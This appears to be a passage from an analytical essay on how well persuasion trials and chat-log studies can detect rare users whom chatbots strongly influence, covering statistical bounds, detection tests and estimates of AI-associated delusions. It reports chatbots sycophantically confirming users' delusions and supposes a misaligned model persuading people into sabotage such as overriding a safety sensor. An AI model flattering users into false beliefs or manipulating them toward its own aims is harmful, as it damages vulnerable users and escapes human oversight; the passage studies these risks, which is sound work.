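The obvious remedy would be to look at how far each participant moved. Some trials give part of this information by reporting how many people changed sides. In the comparison with experts, 48% of people who initially opposed the statement supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked to a human, depending on the kind of persuader. But these counts treat a move from 49 to 51 the same as a move from 5 to 95.

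Raw changes also include a lot of noise, because people rarely give exactly the same answer twice. In the Canadian experiment, supporters of Mark Carney who had said they were certain to vote became slightly less certain after talking to a model that favoured him. The model probably didn't cause the drop, because these supporters had started at 100, the top of the scale, and random variation could only lower their answers. A few very large changes in a trial might therefore be strong responses or careless clicks, and telling them apart is a separate statistical problem.

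Conspiracy theories are a harder test of persuasion than most policy questions, because believers have often defended them for years. Costello, Pennycook and Rand reported in 2024 that conversations with an AI reduced people's belief in such theories, and that the reduction lasted at least two months. In 2026 Costello and colleagues reported that models can also persuade people to believe conspiracy theories. Chatbots can evidently influence unusual and firmly held beliefs, though these results are again averages.

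### Who and what the trials leave out

The people most likely to have an extreme response are largely missing from these trials, partly by design. Sabour and colleagues excluded anyone who reported a mental or physical health condition or was receiving treatment for one. This was a sensible way to protect participants from a manipulative adviser, but it makes the results weak evidence about people in crisis.

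Other trials filtered people less directly. The three by Hackenburg's teams recruited adults through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for money. They required fluent English and tested whether applicants could write a proper answer or were paying attention. Someone having a psychotic episode would be less likely to sign up and less likely to pass. Carrillo and colleagues invited 2,545 people aged 18 to 69, and 814 of them completed all four weekly conversations. People who drop out of such a study, or who already talk to a chatbot for hours every day, may well respond differently from those who complete it. None of these four trials included anyone under 18.

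The conversations were also brief. Most lasted between seven and 14 minutes, and even the Italian participants had only four. Participants had no history with the system, unlike someone who has confided in the same chatbot every night for six months. Akbulut and colleagues name companionship, romance and mental health among the settings they did not study.

These experiments tested only small requests. The most demanding were to sign a petition, give up a bonus of a few pounds or click repeatedly on a screen. Ethical limits on such research will make it hard to learn how people respond to larger requests.

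Some of these differences probably make the trials overstate how much a conversation in daily life would affect a typical user. Participants were paid to pay attention, while an ordinary user can close the window. Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that many people would choose to sit through long, fact-filled political arguments with a chatbot. This is less reassuring about someone who is isolated and already talks to a chatbot all evening without being paid.

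### Whether low stakes exaggerate the effect

A developer could reply that these experiments make models look more dangerous than they are because the participants had so little at stake. Someone with no firm view about protecting trees loses nothing by agreeing with a chatbot. If the chatbot asked them to break into a building, they would think harder and notice that the request was strange.

The trials give this reply some support. In the first petition study, talking to a model made people much more likely to sign, but it raised the average donation by only 8 pence and the number of clicks in a tedious fundraising task by only 2.3 out of a possible 100. The effect on clicks was no longer statistically significant when Hackenburg and colleagues left out one of the eight petitions. Akbulut and colleagues saw a similar pattern on public policy. About 40% of the people who talked to the model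 were willing to sign a petition, compared with 34% of those who read the cards, but the model made no significant difference to whether they donated. The Save the Children experiment is an exception because the model had a large effect on real donations, though giving a pound to a well-known charity is a very small sacrifice.

For most people, an effect on petitions would probably shrink a great deal if the request were dangerous, but it may shrink less for some. A person with a severe delusion may not weigh the risks in the usual way. Someone who already wants to take the dangerous action may need only some encouragement, and in the petition studies encouragement worked best on people who already agreed.

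The reply also assumes that the person knows the stakes are high. Many of the people Sabour and colleagues tested chose harmful options on the advice of a model they considered helpful. Similarly, an engineer who would refuse to sabotage a plant may override a pressure sensor if a model has convinced him that it is faulty, because he thinks of this as routine maintenance. Experiments on everyday decisions may then predict his behaviour better than the seriousness of the consequences would suggest.

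## Why experiments miss rare strong responders

A strong responder is someone who changes far more than most people do in response to an influence attempt. If one participant in 1,000 were a strong responder, a typical persuasion trial would produce much the same results as if there were none. Larger trials would help, but only to a limited extent.

### The outcome that nobody observes

Suppose Maria would rate her support for closing a local power station at 70 after talking to a chatbot about it, and at 40 after a chat about gardening. Statisticians call these numbers her potential outcomes and write them as Y(1) = 70 and Y(0) = 40. The chatbot's effect on Maria is the difference, Y(1) − Y(0) = 30 points. Researchers can observe only one of the two numbers in a trial, and her rating before the conversation gives only a rough estimate of the other.

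Random assignment shows how outcomes with treatment, Y(1), and without it, Y(0), each vary across the population, which is enough to estimate the average effect. But the two groups contain different people, so the trial doesn't show which Y(1) belongs with which Y(0). *Sharp Bounds on the Distribution of Treatment Effects and Their Statistical Inference* (Fan and Park, 2010) calculates how much researchers can still infer about individual effects.

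Suppose 30% of people sign a petition after talking to a chatbot, compared with 20% of the control group. The chatbot might have persuaded 10% of people to sign and deterred nobody. Or it might have persuaded 30% and deterred the 20% who would otherwise have signed. Both cases, and any in between, would produce the same data.

The limits here come from a rule called the Fréchet–Hoeffding bounds. The share of people who would sign either way can't be more than the smaller of the two percentages, which is 20%. It also can't be less than the amount by which the two percentages add up to more than 100%, which in this case is zero. For scores on a scale, the same rule applies to every pair of scores:

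max(F₁(a) + F₀(b) − 1, 0) ≤ F(a, b) ≤ min(F₁(a), F₀(b))

F₁(a) is the share of people who would score a or less after the conversation, F₀(b) is the share who would score b or less without it, and F(a, b) is the share for whom both are true. A trial estimates F₁ and F₀ but not F.

### What two identical groups can hide

This ambiguity can hide very large effects. Suppose researchers record how far each person's answer on a 0–100 scale changes during a session, and in both groups the changes follow a bell curve with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 25 points. The chatbot could have moved some people by more than 80 points, even though it appears to have had no effect.

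If someone's answer would fall by no more than 40 points without the chatbot and rise by no more than 40 with it, the chatbot's effect on that person is at most 80. Anyone it moves further must therefore break one of those two limits. About 5.5% of the control group fall by more than 40 points, and about 5.5% of the conversation group rise by more than 40, so the answer is at most 11%. Fan and Park give a general formula, which amounts to trying every such pair of cut-offs and keeping the smallest total:

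largest possible share moved by more than δ = 1 − max over y of [F₁(y) − F₀(y − δ)]

For 11% of people to move that far while the groups stayed identical, the other 89% would have to move about 10 points the other way on average. Almost everyone would doubt this, but only because of what they already know about people, since the trial's data are fully consistent with it.

Real applications can produce equally wide ranges. *Structured Payment in Pawnshop Borrowing* (2026) uses these bounds to estimate that between 28% and 96% of borrowers benefited from a structured repayment plan. Fan and Park show that researchers can usually narrow the range by comparing people who share characteristics such as age. The original limit on strong responders can also be looser than necessary when the scale has whole-number steps, and Zhang and Richardson (2024) derive a tighter one in *Bounds on the Distribution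 of a Sum of Two Random Variables*.

The data can also show the minimum share of people who responded. *Off-Label Smirnov* (Simonsohn, 2024) gives an example. If 72% of one group would pay $24 for a bottle of red wine and 42% of another group would pay $24 for a bottle of white, at least 30% of people must value the red more highly. If participants name a price instead, a researcher can calculate this gap at every price and use the largest one as the minimum. Simonsohn warns that this minimum tends to be low, so the true share could be 70% when the minimum is only 20%.

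The upper limit is much simpler if we assume that the conversation moves nobody backwards. The share of people it moves by at least t points is then at most the average effect divided by t (Markov's inequality). If a tenth of people move by 80 points, they add 8 points to the average, and nobody else's change offsets that. An average effect of 8 points therefore allows at most 10% of people to move by 80 points or more, which is the share that moved that far among the ten invented people in the first section. But the average effect would have to be below 0.00008 points to rule out one person in a million moving that far.

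Economists call the assumption that a treatment moves nobody in the opposite direction monotone treatment response, and *Partial Identification of Distributional Parameters in Triangular Systems* (2014) notes its wide use in research on welfare policy and medical treatment. It is less safe for persuasion because some people resent being pushed. If a chatbot moved 5% of its users up by 80 points and annoyed another 50% into moving down by 8, the average effect would be zero.

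### Looking for one person in 1,000

In a version of the example with some strong responders, each group has 10,000 people, and changes in the control group still follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 25 points. The conversation has no effect on 999 people in 1,000 and moves the remaining one up by 80 points. The conversation group contains about ten strong responders, and a population of 1.2 billion users would contain 1.2 million. Researchers could look for strong responders in four ways.

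The usual way is to compare means. The ten strong responders raise their group's average by 0.08 points. The standard error, which is the typical size of a chance difference between the groups, is 25 × √(2/10,000), or about 0.35 points. This trial has about a 6% chance of a statistically significant result, when it would have a 5% chance if the conversation did nothing at all. To raise that to 80%, each group would need

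2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 25² / 0.08² ≈ 1.5 million people,

where 1.96 comes from the usual 5% standard for significance and 0.84 from the 80% target. That is roughly 30 times as many people, over the two groups, as have taken part in the persuasion trials described earlier. A chatbot company has enough users for such a trial, but a significant result still wouldn't distinguish a few strong responders from a tiny shift in everybody.

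Strong responders also spread the answers out, so the researchers could compare variances (the squares of the standard deviations). The variance rises from 625 to about 631, or 1%. In groups of this size, chance alone typically makes the two variances differ by about 2%, and an 80% chance of detecting the rise would take roughly 300,000 people per group. That is a fifth of what the comparison of means requires, but the result would also be ambiguous. The variance would rise by the same amount even without strong responders if individual effects varied around zero with a standard deviation of 2.5 points.

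Counting the people who change a great deal is more promising. How well it works depends on what else produces large changes.

| Other source of large changes | Control group members who rise by at least 80 | Conversation group members who rise by at least 80 | Typical chance difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Bell-curve noise, as in the example | 7 | 12 | 4 |
| Careless clicks by 1% of people | 100 | 110 | 14 |

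In the first case, ten against none is strong evidence, since chance would produce a split that lopsided about twice in 1,000 trials. In the second, noise pushes seven people in each group past 80 points and pulls about half of the strong responders below that line, which leaves a difference of five. In the third, a careless click counts as a large rise, so the ten strong responders can't be told apart from 100 people who weren't paying attention.

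Simonsohn's largest gap is no better at revealing rare strong responders. Even with unlimited data, it would show only that at least nine people in 10,000 moved upwards by some amount. With two groups of 10,000, chance alone typically produces a gap about ten times as large.

Finally, the researchers could measure an act that people don't perform by accident, such as handing over a work password. Suppose none of the 10,000 people in the conversation group does it. If each person had a probability p of doing it, the chance of seeing no cases would be (1 − p)^10,000, which falls to 5% when p is about 3 in 10,000. This is the rule of three, in which zero cases among n people give a 95% upper limit on p of about 3/n.

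A result of zero would therefore rule out a rate of 1 in 1,000 but not a rate of 3 in 10,000, which is 360,000 people among 1.2 billion users. Lowering the limit to one in a million would take three million participants with no cases among them. The rule also holds only if the participants are a random sample of users, and persuasion trials tend to leave out people in crisis.

### Tests for rare and dramatic responses

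Statisticians have designed tests for situations where only a few people respond to a treatment. An ordinary rank test orders people by outcome and gives each step up the order equal weight, but most of that order is noise if only a handful of people respond. Rosenbaum's *Confidence Intervals for Uncommon but Dramatic Responses to Treatment* (2007) discusses tests that give nearly equal weight to low and middling outcomes and steeply rising weight to the highest ones. These tests are much more powerful when only a few people respond, but dramatically. They could detect an effect but not give a plausible range for its size until Rosenbaum proposed a way to do so. The paper's examples cover smoking and birth weight, and DNA damage in aluminium workers.

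His method draws on a related family of tests, which are based on the highest result in small sets of people. In a persuasion trial, a researcher could draw many random sets of ten participants from the two groups combined and count how often the person with the largest change in each set had talked to the chatbot. If the groups were the same size and the chatbot had no effect, this would happen about half the time.

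In *Randomization Inference beyond the Sharp Null* (2021), Caughey, Dafoe and colleagues use tests of this kind to count strong responders. They ask how surprising the data would be if at most k people had an effect above some threshold, and raise k until the data are no longer surprising. They reanalysed data on 20 people exposed to benzene and 20 similar people who were not. They concluded with 90% confidence that benzene increases chromosome damage in at least 15 of the 40, and by 5 or more on the study's scale in at least nine. The method doesn't assume that people respond alike or that their responses follow a bell curve.

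Such a test can prove that strong responders exist, but an inability argument requires showing that they don't exist or are extremely rare. Researchers can invert the test to get an upper limit on the share of strong responders, but a valid limit can't be lower than the largest share consistent with the data, which was 11% for the two identical groups.

Another approach asks how rare and how weak an effect can be before no test can find it. Suppose that most of n measurements come from a standard bell curve, while a small fraction ε come from a bell curve shifted up by μ standard deviations. The mathematician Yuri Ingster found a sharp boundary between the cases that a test can detect and the cases that none can. Donoho and Jin (2004), in *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures*, express the rarity as ε = n^(−β) and the size of the shift as μ = √(2r log n). In large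 samples, a good test will almost always detect the mixture if r is above

- β − 1/2, when β is between 1/2 and 3/4
- (1 − √(1 − β))², when β is between 3/4 and 1.

Every test fails below this boundary. With 10,000 people and one strong responder in 1,000, β is 3/4, so detection requires r above 1/4 and μ above about 2.15 standard deviations, or 54 points. The strong responders in the example move by 80 points, which is above the boundary. If they were one in 5,000, the boundary would be 78 points.

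Ingster's boundary doesn't say how to find a mixture of unknown size and rarity. Donoho and Jin do this with a test called higher criticism, which they developed from a story told by the statistician John Tukey. A young psychologist runs 250 tests and is proud that 11 are significant at the 5% level, until a senior colleague points out that chance alone would produce 12.5. Higher criticism makes this comparison at many levels of significance. For a persuasion trial it would work like this:

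1. For each participant, calculate how often a change at least that large would occur if the conversation had no effect. This is the participant's p-value.
2. Choose a level α, such as 1%, and find the share of participants whose p-values are below it.
3. Subtract α, which is the share expected by chance, and divide by √(α(1 − α)/n), the typical chance variation in that share.
4. Repeat for other levels and take the largest result.

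Donoho and Jin show that this test succeeds throughout the detectable region even when ε and μ are unknown. They also found that the best place to look is further into the tail than the typical strong responder. High values from strong responders are rare there, but the number of high values from noise falls faster.

The first step is difficult in persuasion trials because the p-values depend on exactly how often noise produces very large changes. Researchers would have to estimate this from the control group, where only about seven people in 10,000 rise by 80 points or more. If large chance changes are slightly more common than a bell curve implies, the test may report strong responders who don't exist. The boundary is also a result about very large samples, and a trial with only ten strong responders could miss them by chance.

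### The dispute over antidepressants

Stone and colleagues looked for strong responders to antidepressants by pooling 232 placebo-controlled trials, with 73,388 patients, that drug companies submitted to the US Food and Drug Administration between 1979 and 2016. On a 52-point scale of depression, patients improved by an average of 9.8 points on a drug and 8.0 on a placebo. This 1.8-point difference could come from a slight benefit for nearly everyone or a large benefit for a few.

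Stone and colleagues fitted mixture models, which treat a distribution as several overlapping bell curves and estimate the size and position of each. A model with three curves fitted best, and the curves had the same positions in both groups but different sizes.

| Type of response | Average improvement (points) | Share of patients on a drug | Share of patients on a placebo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 16.0 | 24.5% | 9.6% |
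| Non-specific | 8.9 | 63.3% | 68.9% |
| Minimal | 1.7 | 12.2% | 21.5% |

These figures reproduce both averages, so the different mix of responses can account for the whole benefit. Stone and colleagues inferred that about 15% of patients (24.5% minus 9.6%) benefit substantially from the drug itself.

Meyerson, Pieper and Hoyle (2023), in *Use of Quantile Treatment Effects Analysis to Describe Antidepressant Response*, doubted that the three curves correspond to three kinds of patient. A few bell curves added together can match almost any lopsided shape, so a good fit is weak evidence of separate groups. They analysed summary data on the 57,313 patients with severe depression under a different assumption, rank similarity. Roughly, this means that a patient who improves more on the drug than 55% of the drug group would also have improved more on a placebo than 55% of the placebo group. If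 so, subtracting each percentile of improvement in the placebo group from the same percentile in the drug group gives the drug's effect on individual patients at that percentile.

Patients' median improvement in score was 46.7% on a drug and 33.3% on a placebo. The drug group did better at every percentile that Meyerson and colleagues examined, by about 3 to 14 percentage points. These results may mean that nearly everyone with severe depression benefits, many of them only a little.

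Rank similarity is no more certain than the three curves. If some patients have a biology that responds only to the drug, they will rank much higher on the drug than on a placebo, and the method will understate how much patients differ. Meyerson and colleagues could check the assumption against only one characteristic, how depressed patients were at the start. It passed when they measured improvement as a percentage and failed slightly when they measured it in points.

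Both accounts fit the data, although they differ on a group as large as 15% of patients. Neither analysis could have found an unusual response in one patient in 1,000, because Stone and colleagues required each curve to cover at least 1% of patients, and Meyerson and colleagues looked only between the 5th and 95th percentiles. Such trials also usually exclude people who have recently been suicidal or who have other serious illnesses, which made unusual responses even harder to find.

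### What better experiments could recover

Researchers can learn more from the same number of people by reducing the noise, for example by asking several questions about the same belief and averaging the answers. With four equally good questions whose errors are independent, the standard deviation in the example would fall from 25 points to 12.5. If the researchers then counted everyone who rose by at least 50 points, they would expect 0.3 people in the control group and nearly all ten strong responders in the conversation group. This works only if the noise comes from the way people answer, and not from real 25-point swings in their opinions over an afternoon.

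Researchers could also test the same people again. In the example, about 12 people in the conversation group rise by at least 80 points, seven of them by chance. If all 12 return for a conversation on another subject, each of those seven has less than a one in 1,000 chance of rising that much again. The five strong responders each have an even chance, provided that the new subject affects them as much as the first. A neutral conversation in between would help to identify people whose answers vary widely regardless of the subject. This design finds people who are easily persuaded in general, but it could miss someone who is easily persuaded on only one subject, such as his late wife.

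For a drug that wears off quickly, doctors can switch a patient between the drug and a placebo several times and observe something close to both potential outcomes. That is harder with persuasion because people remember the arguments they have heard. Records from before the trial are a partial substitute. *Bounds on Distributional Treatment Effect Parameters using Panel Data* (2020) uses workers' earlier outcomes to bound how losing a job affects different workers.

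Measures of behaviour can be much less noisy than measures of opinion, because people often click on the wrong part of a scale but rarely transfer money to a stranger by mistake. Suppose that all the strong responders in the example perform some unusual act after the conversation and nobody else in either group does. Six cases in one group and none in the other would be statistically significant, and a trial with 10,000 people per group would have about a 93% chance of finding at least that many. The same trial had a 6% chance of finding a significant difference when the researchers compared average opinions. It is difficult to find an act that is drastic enough to be informative but safe enough to test. A staged request for a password that opens nothing might qualify, though participants may guess that a request made during a study is harmless.

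The other option is an enriched sample, which includes more of the people who researchers suspect will respond strongly. Suppose one person in 50 was recently bereaved, and all the strong responders are in that group. They are still one in 1,000 of the population, but one in 20 of the bereaved. If a trial recruited only bereaved people, the average effect would be 4 points instead of 0.08, and researchers would need about 760 people per group instead of 1.5 million. To estimate the number of strong responders among all users, they would also need to know how many users are recently bereaved.

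Researchers can also use people's early responses to enrich a trial's sample. Meyerson and colleagues propose giving every patient a placebo for six weeks before random assignment, to see whether those who improve partly on the placebo gain the most from the drug. If they do, later trials could enrol only such patients. A persuasion trial could similarly begin with short, harmless conversations, then concentrate on the people whose views changed most.

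Enrichment is hardest to justify for the people we would learn most from studying, such as those in the middle of a psychotic episode. It also depends on a good guess about who the strong responders are. From a trial of bereaved people, for example, we would learn nothing about strong responders who were sleepless or in debt.

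## How often harmful influence shows up in real chatbot use

Persuasion trials are too small to find very rare strong responders, but chatbot companies hold records of billions of real conversations. Researchers have begun to search these records for signs that a chatbot is distorting its users' beliefs or taking over their decisions. These searches can include people whom trials leave out, including some in crisis. But because users weren't randomly assigned to use a chatbot or not, it is hard to tell what the chatbot caused.

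### Disempowerment in 1.5 million conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million conversations from one week of December 2025 on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer chatbot, to look for "situational disempowerment". A conversation is disempowering in this sense if it leaves the user with false beliefs about the world, leads them to value judgements that aren't really their own, or gets them to act against their values.

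A transcript rarely shows what someone truly values, so the researchers mostly measured disempowerment potential, or whether a conversation could have had one of these effects. They rated each kind of potential as none, mild, moderate or severe.

| Kind of potential | What it means | Example of a severe case |
|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | The chatbot could give the user false beliefs | It confirms that the government is plotting against the user |
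| Value judgement distortion | The user hands moral judgements to the chatbot | The user trusts nobody else's ethical guidance |
| Action distortion | The user hands personal decisions to the chatbot | The user asks it what to do in most areas of life |

A small model first discarded conversations with little bearing on the question, such as purely technical ones. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the remaining 110,233 for potential harm. Where it rated the potential moderate or severe, it also checked for signs of actual harm, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message the chatbot had drafted.

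The first step also removed conversations in which the user showed malicious intent. This makes sense for a study of disempowerment, but it probably excludes users whom the chatbot encouraged to do harm they already had in mind.

Severe reality distortion potential appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Severe cases of the other two kinds were rarer, but each appeared in more than one conversation in 10,000. Sharma and colleagues calculate that if a chatbot had 100 million conversations a day, about 76,000 of them would have severe reality distortion potential.

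Signs of actual reality distortion appeared in 0.048% of conversations (about one in 2,100), and signs of actual action distortion appeared in 0.018%. The researchers found no clear cases of actual value judgement distortion. They think the true rates are probably higher, because a user who regrets taking a chatbot's advice may never return to say so. Some of the users who adopted false beliefs ended relationships, moved away or confronted supposed conspirators, and most still held the beliefs when the conversation ended.

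Rates varied widely by subject. Moderate or severe potential of some kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, about 5% of those about health or about society and culture, and less than 1% of those about software development, which accounted for about 40% of all use.

Rates were higher when users were in a vulnerable state, were emotionally attached to the chatbot, depended on it to get through the day, or treated it as an authority. About one conversation in 300 showed severe vulnerability. Disempowerment potential and signs that the harm had happened both generally became more common as each characteristic became more pronounced. These are correlations, and they may be partly artificial because the same model rated both the user's state and the harm from the same transcript.

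Sharma and colleagues looked for a trend in more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate or severe potential became more common over the year, with a sharp rise around June 2025, but stayed below 10%. The rise came shortly after Anthropic released two new models, but it was too gradual for the releases alone to explain. It also occurred within the riskiest subjects, so a shift towards those subjects can't fully explain it either. Users may have become more willing to confide in the chatbot. Or they may have sent less feedback about simple mistakes as the models made fewer of them, which would have left a larger share of personal conversations in the sample.

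Users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential, including those in which they seemed to have adopted a false belief. They did so less often than average when they had acted on the chatbot's advice and regretted it. Training models on such ratings could therefore encourage the behaviour by accident. In the researchers' tests, however, a preference model (which scores responses during training) neither encouraged nor discouraged it much.

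### Signs of crisis among ChatGPT users

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives estimates for users rather than conversations. They cover psychosis (losing touch with reality), mania (extreme energy, often with inflated confidence) and two other kinds of distress. This table applies OpenAI's rates from October 2025 to the 1.2 billion weekly users it reported a year later.

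| Sign | Share of weekly users | People among 1.2 billion users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 840,000 | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.8 million | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.8 million | 0.03% |

The three groups overlap, so the numbers can't be added together. For suicide, the share of users includes only explicit signs, while the share of messages also includes implicit ones. OpenAI says these initial estimates may change substantially as its methods and users change.

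These figures measure people's condition, not ChatGPT's effect on them. Someone who has had schizophrenia for 20 years and tells ChatGPT about the voices he hears would presumably count, even if it responded perfectly and he felt better afterwards. Someone ChatGPT talked into a disastrous investment would not count unless he also showed one of these signs.

### False alarms when true cases are rare

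Large-scale searches of chat logs have to rely on automatic classifiers, and even a very accurate classifier can produce mostly false alarms when the events it looks for are rare. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 is a true case, and a classifier catches every true case but also wrongly flags 0.1% of the other conversations. In a million conversations, it would flag all 100 true cases and about 1,000 others, so about 91% of its flags would be false alarms even though it classified 99.9% of all conversations correctly.

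OpenAI compares its measurements to tests for a rare disease. It accepts some false alarms because a stricter classifier would miss too many real cases.

If the error rates are known, it is easy to correct for them. Let f be the share of users the classifier flags, s the share of true cases it catches, and q the share of other users it wrongly flags. The true share of cases is then

(f − q) / (s − q).

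OpenAI's post doesn't give s or q, or explain whether its estimates already allow for errors. If 0.07% were simply the share of users flagged, and the classifier caught 80% of true cases, the number of people affected would depend heavily on the false-positive rate:

| Other users wrongly flagged | True share of users | People among 1.2 billion users | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.088% | 1,050,000 | 100% |
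| 2 in 10,000 | 0.063% | 750,000 | 71% |
| 5 in 10,000 | 0.025% | 300,000 | 29% |
| 7 in 10,000 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

False flags also add up across a user's messages. The average ChatGPT user sent about 25 messages a week in mid-2025. If a classifier checked each message separately and wrongly flagged one in 50,000, it would wrongly flag about five users in 10,000 every week.

Sharma and colleagues checked their main classifier against human ratings of 50 conversations. It matched the human rating exactly 74% of the time and was within one level 96% of the time. This suggests it could broadly tell mild cases from severe ones, but 50 conversations are far too few to measure a false-positive rate below one in 1,000. Even if the classifier had made no false alarms in 50 random conversations, the true rate could still be as high as about 6%, by the rule of three.

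The classifier for users who treat the chatbot as an authority wrongly flagged conversations in which users demanded that the chatbot call them "Master", which is the reverse of what the researchers were looking for. The first filter also missed relevant conversations, discarding about 12% of those that the full classifiers would have rated moderate or severe on at least one measure. The researchers say their results give a broad picture, not precise rates.

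Clinicians could estimate the share of false alarms to within about seven percentage points by reading only 200 randomly chosen flagged conversations. They might still disagree about individual conversations. When OpenAI asked clinicians to judge ChatGPT's replies to people in distress, they agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. Estimating how many cases the classifier missed would be much harder, because reviewers would have to read thousands of unflagged conversations to find one. Reviewers also need users' permission to read private conversations, and users who give it may differ from those who refuse.

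### Surveys and medical records

Researchers outside the AI companies can survey people about those they know. For *In Search Of AI Psychosis* (Astral Codex Ten, 2025), the psychiatrist Scott Alexander surveyed 4,156 readers of his blog without telling them the subject in advance. He asked whether they or anyone among their family, co-workers and 100 closest friends had shown signs of AI psychosis. They reported 77 cases.

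Alexander assumed that each reader had about 150 such people, for a total of 623,400 people, or one case for every 8,000. Since chatbots had been popular for only a year or so, he treated this as a yearly rate and rounded it to one in 10,000. To test the method, he also asked how many of these people were called Michael or had an identical twin. The answers implied rates of 1.2% and 0.3%, close to the known rates of 1.3% and 0.4%.

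In most of the 60 reported cases that Alexander could classify, the person already had a psychotic illness (19 cases) or another major risk factor (19 cases). Another 16 people had become somewhat eccentric, for example by developing odd mathematical theories. The remaining six had become fully psychotic with no known history of psychosis or other risk factor, so Alexander put the rate for such cases at about one in 100,000 a year.

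At these rates, a population of 1.2 billion would have about 120,000 cases a year by the loose definition and 12,000 by the strict one. False alarms could affect the survey too. Only about 71 readers reported a case, so if even 1% of all readers had answered yes by mistake or as a joke, most of the positive answers would be false. That many errors seem unlikely, because most of the readers who reported a case also described it. The survey could also have missed cases, because readers would not know about friends who kept their delusions to themselves.

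Alexander's loose yearly rate is about a seventh of OpenAI's estimate of the share of users who show signs of psychosis or mania each week. Both figures can be right, because OpenAI's estimate includes people whose illness has nothing to do with ChatGPT and may include the same people week after week, while the survey asked only about cases that friends or relatives blamed on AI.

Medical records contain fewer cases, but a clinician has seen each patient. Aarhus University's *New research* describes a search of psychiatric records in the Central Denmark Region for words such as "chatbot" and "ChatGPT". Chatbot use seemed to have harmed 38 of the about 54,000 patients seen by the region's psychiatric services in the period, or roughly one in 1,400. The most common apparent harms involved delusions, suicidal thoughts or eating disorders. The true rate could be far higher, because clinicians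 did not routinely ask about chatbots.

*Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting* reports a similar search at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee, covering December 2022 to April 2026. The search found 73 patients with psychosis whose records mentioned AI. The researchers judged that 28 of them had AI psychosis, while 17 had used AI without apparent harm. The other 28 had delusions about AI but no documented conversations with it. In 64% of the AI psychosis cases, the AI had mainly amplified an existing condition by reinforcing distorted ideas.

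Collections of personal accounts can suggest who is missing from other estimates, though they can't provide a rate. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) analysed 185 such accounts, 95 from users and 90 from people who knew a user. About 55% of the accounts described delusions. Loss of insight, meaning the person didn't recognise the beliefs as a symptom, appeared in 60% of the second-hand accounts and 22% of the first-hand ones. People who still believe their delusions are presumably less likely to report them as a problem, so studies that rely on users to recognise their own harm will tend to miss the most serious cases.

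### Reinforcement without a goal

The usual pattern in these studies was sycophancy, a tendency to agree with users and flatter them. Nothing in them suggests that a chatbot was pursuing an aim of its own. In the Claude conversations, reality distortion came mostly from Claude confirming users' existing suspicions when they asked it to, and Claude rarely invented false information. Users then built on the confirmation. In some severe cases, they moved from a vague suspicion to a belief in organised surveillance over 30 to 50 exchanges or more, while Claude used phrases such as "smoking gun".

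*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) provides more detailed evidence, examining about 391,000 messages from 19 people who say that a chatbot harmed them. Nine had developed pseudoscientific theories, on subjects such as faster-than-light travel, and nine had discussed whether the AI was sentient.

*The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) uses chat logs to ask whether chatbots only echo users' delusions or also strengthen them. The chatbots endorsed a delusion in 28.6% of their messages, and the users did so in 15.3% of theirs. A statistical model in which users and chatbots influenced each other fit the data much better than one in which the chatbot did not influence the user, which suggests that the chatbots did strengthen the users' beliefs. But this was not an experiment, and something else, such as a user's lack of sleep, might have made both sides' messages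 more extreme over time.

A misaligned model would need people to do something that served its own aims, which is harder than agreeing with them. For example, a man who believes his neighbours are spying on him is more likely to confront them than to disable a particular alarm system. The cases of action distortion may be more relevant. Some Claude users asked for the exact wording of romantic messages and when to send them, sent them with little or no change, and came back for the next instruction. They were pursuing their own aims, but people with this habit might also follow advice that served someone else's.

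### Conversations, people and causes

The Claude study counts conversations rather than people. Suppose 100,000 users each have ten conversations in a week, and 0.076% of those million conversations, or 760, show severe reality distortion potential. They could come from 760 different people, or from 76 people whose ten conversations were all flagged. The researchers looked at each conversation separately, so they could not tell which was closer to the truth, or whether a user's beliefs had lasted until the following week.

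None of these studies has a comparison group, so they can't show how many people would have had the same beliefs without a chatbot, though many would have. About 100,000 adolescents and young adults in the United States have a first episode of psychosis each year, according to *Development and validation of an electronic health record prediction tool* (2020), a grant summary from the US National Institutes of Health. That is about one for every 3,400 Americans. At the same rate, 1.2 billion people would have about 350,000 first episodes a year, or nearly 7,000 a week, even if chatbots had no effect on anyone.

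The evidence could therefore mean that people with ordinary mental illness are now expressing it through chatbots. People with psychosis have long built delusions around new technology, and the 28 Vanderbilt patients who had delusions about AI without any documented use of it fit that pattern. Illness can also increase chatbot use, since someone who can't sleep and has alienated his friends may talk to ChatGPT all night. In UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*, the researcher Sarma calls this a "chicken and egg" problem and prefers the term "AI-associated psychosis" because nobody yet knows whether the chatbot use causes the psychosis or the psychosis causes the chatbot use.

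The other reading is that deliberate influence could cause harm at least this often. If chatbots can push some users into drastic decisions merely by being agreeable, a model that was trying to influence them could presumably push more of them further. This could be true even if chatbots didn't cause most of the cases. If Claude made the difference in only 1% of the conversations with signs of actual reality distortion, that would be about one conversation in 200,000, or nearly 500 a day for a chatbot with 100 million daily conversations.

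Both readings are probably right about some users, but the available data can't show how many. The acts counted in the floor are also fairly modest. Ending a marriage because of a delusion is drastic and may ruin someone's life, but it isn't evidence that the same person would sabotage a power station. The records weaken the inability argument's assumption that a chatbot can only nudge people, but they don't show that it could get anyone to do something catastrophic.

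Most of the Vanderbilt cases came after May 2024, when OpenAI released GPT-4o, a notably sycophantic model. This timing is slight evidence that the model contributed, but ChatGPT also gained many users after that date, and clinicians became more likely to ask about it.

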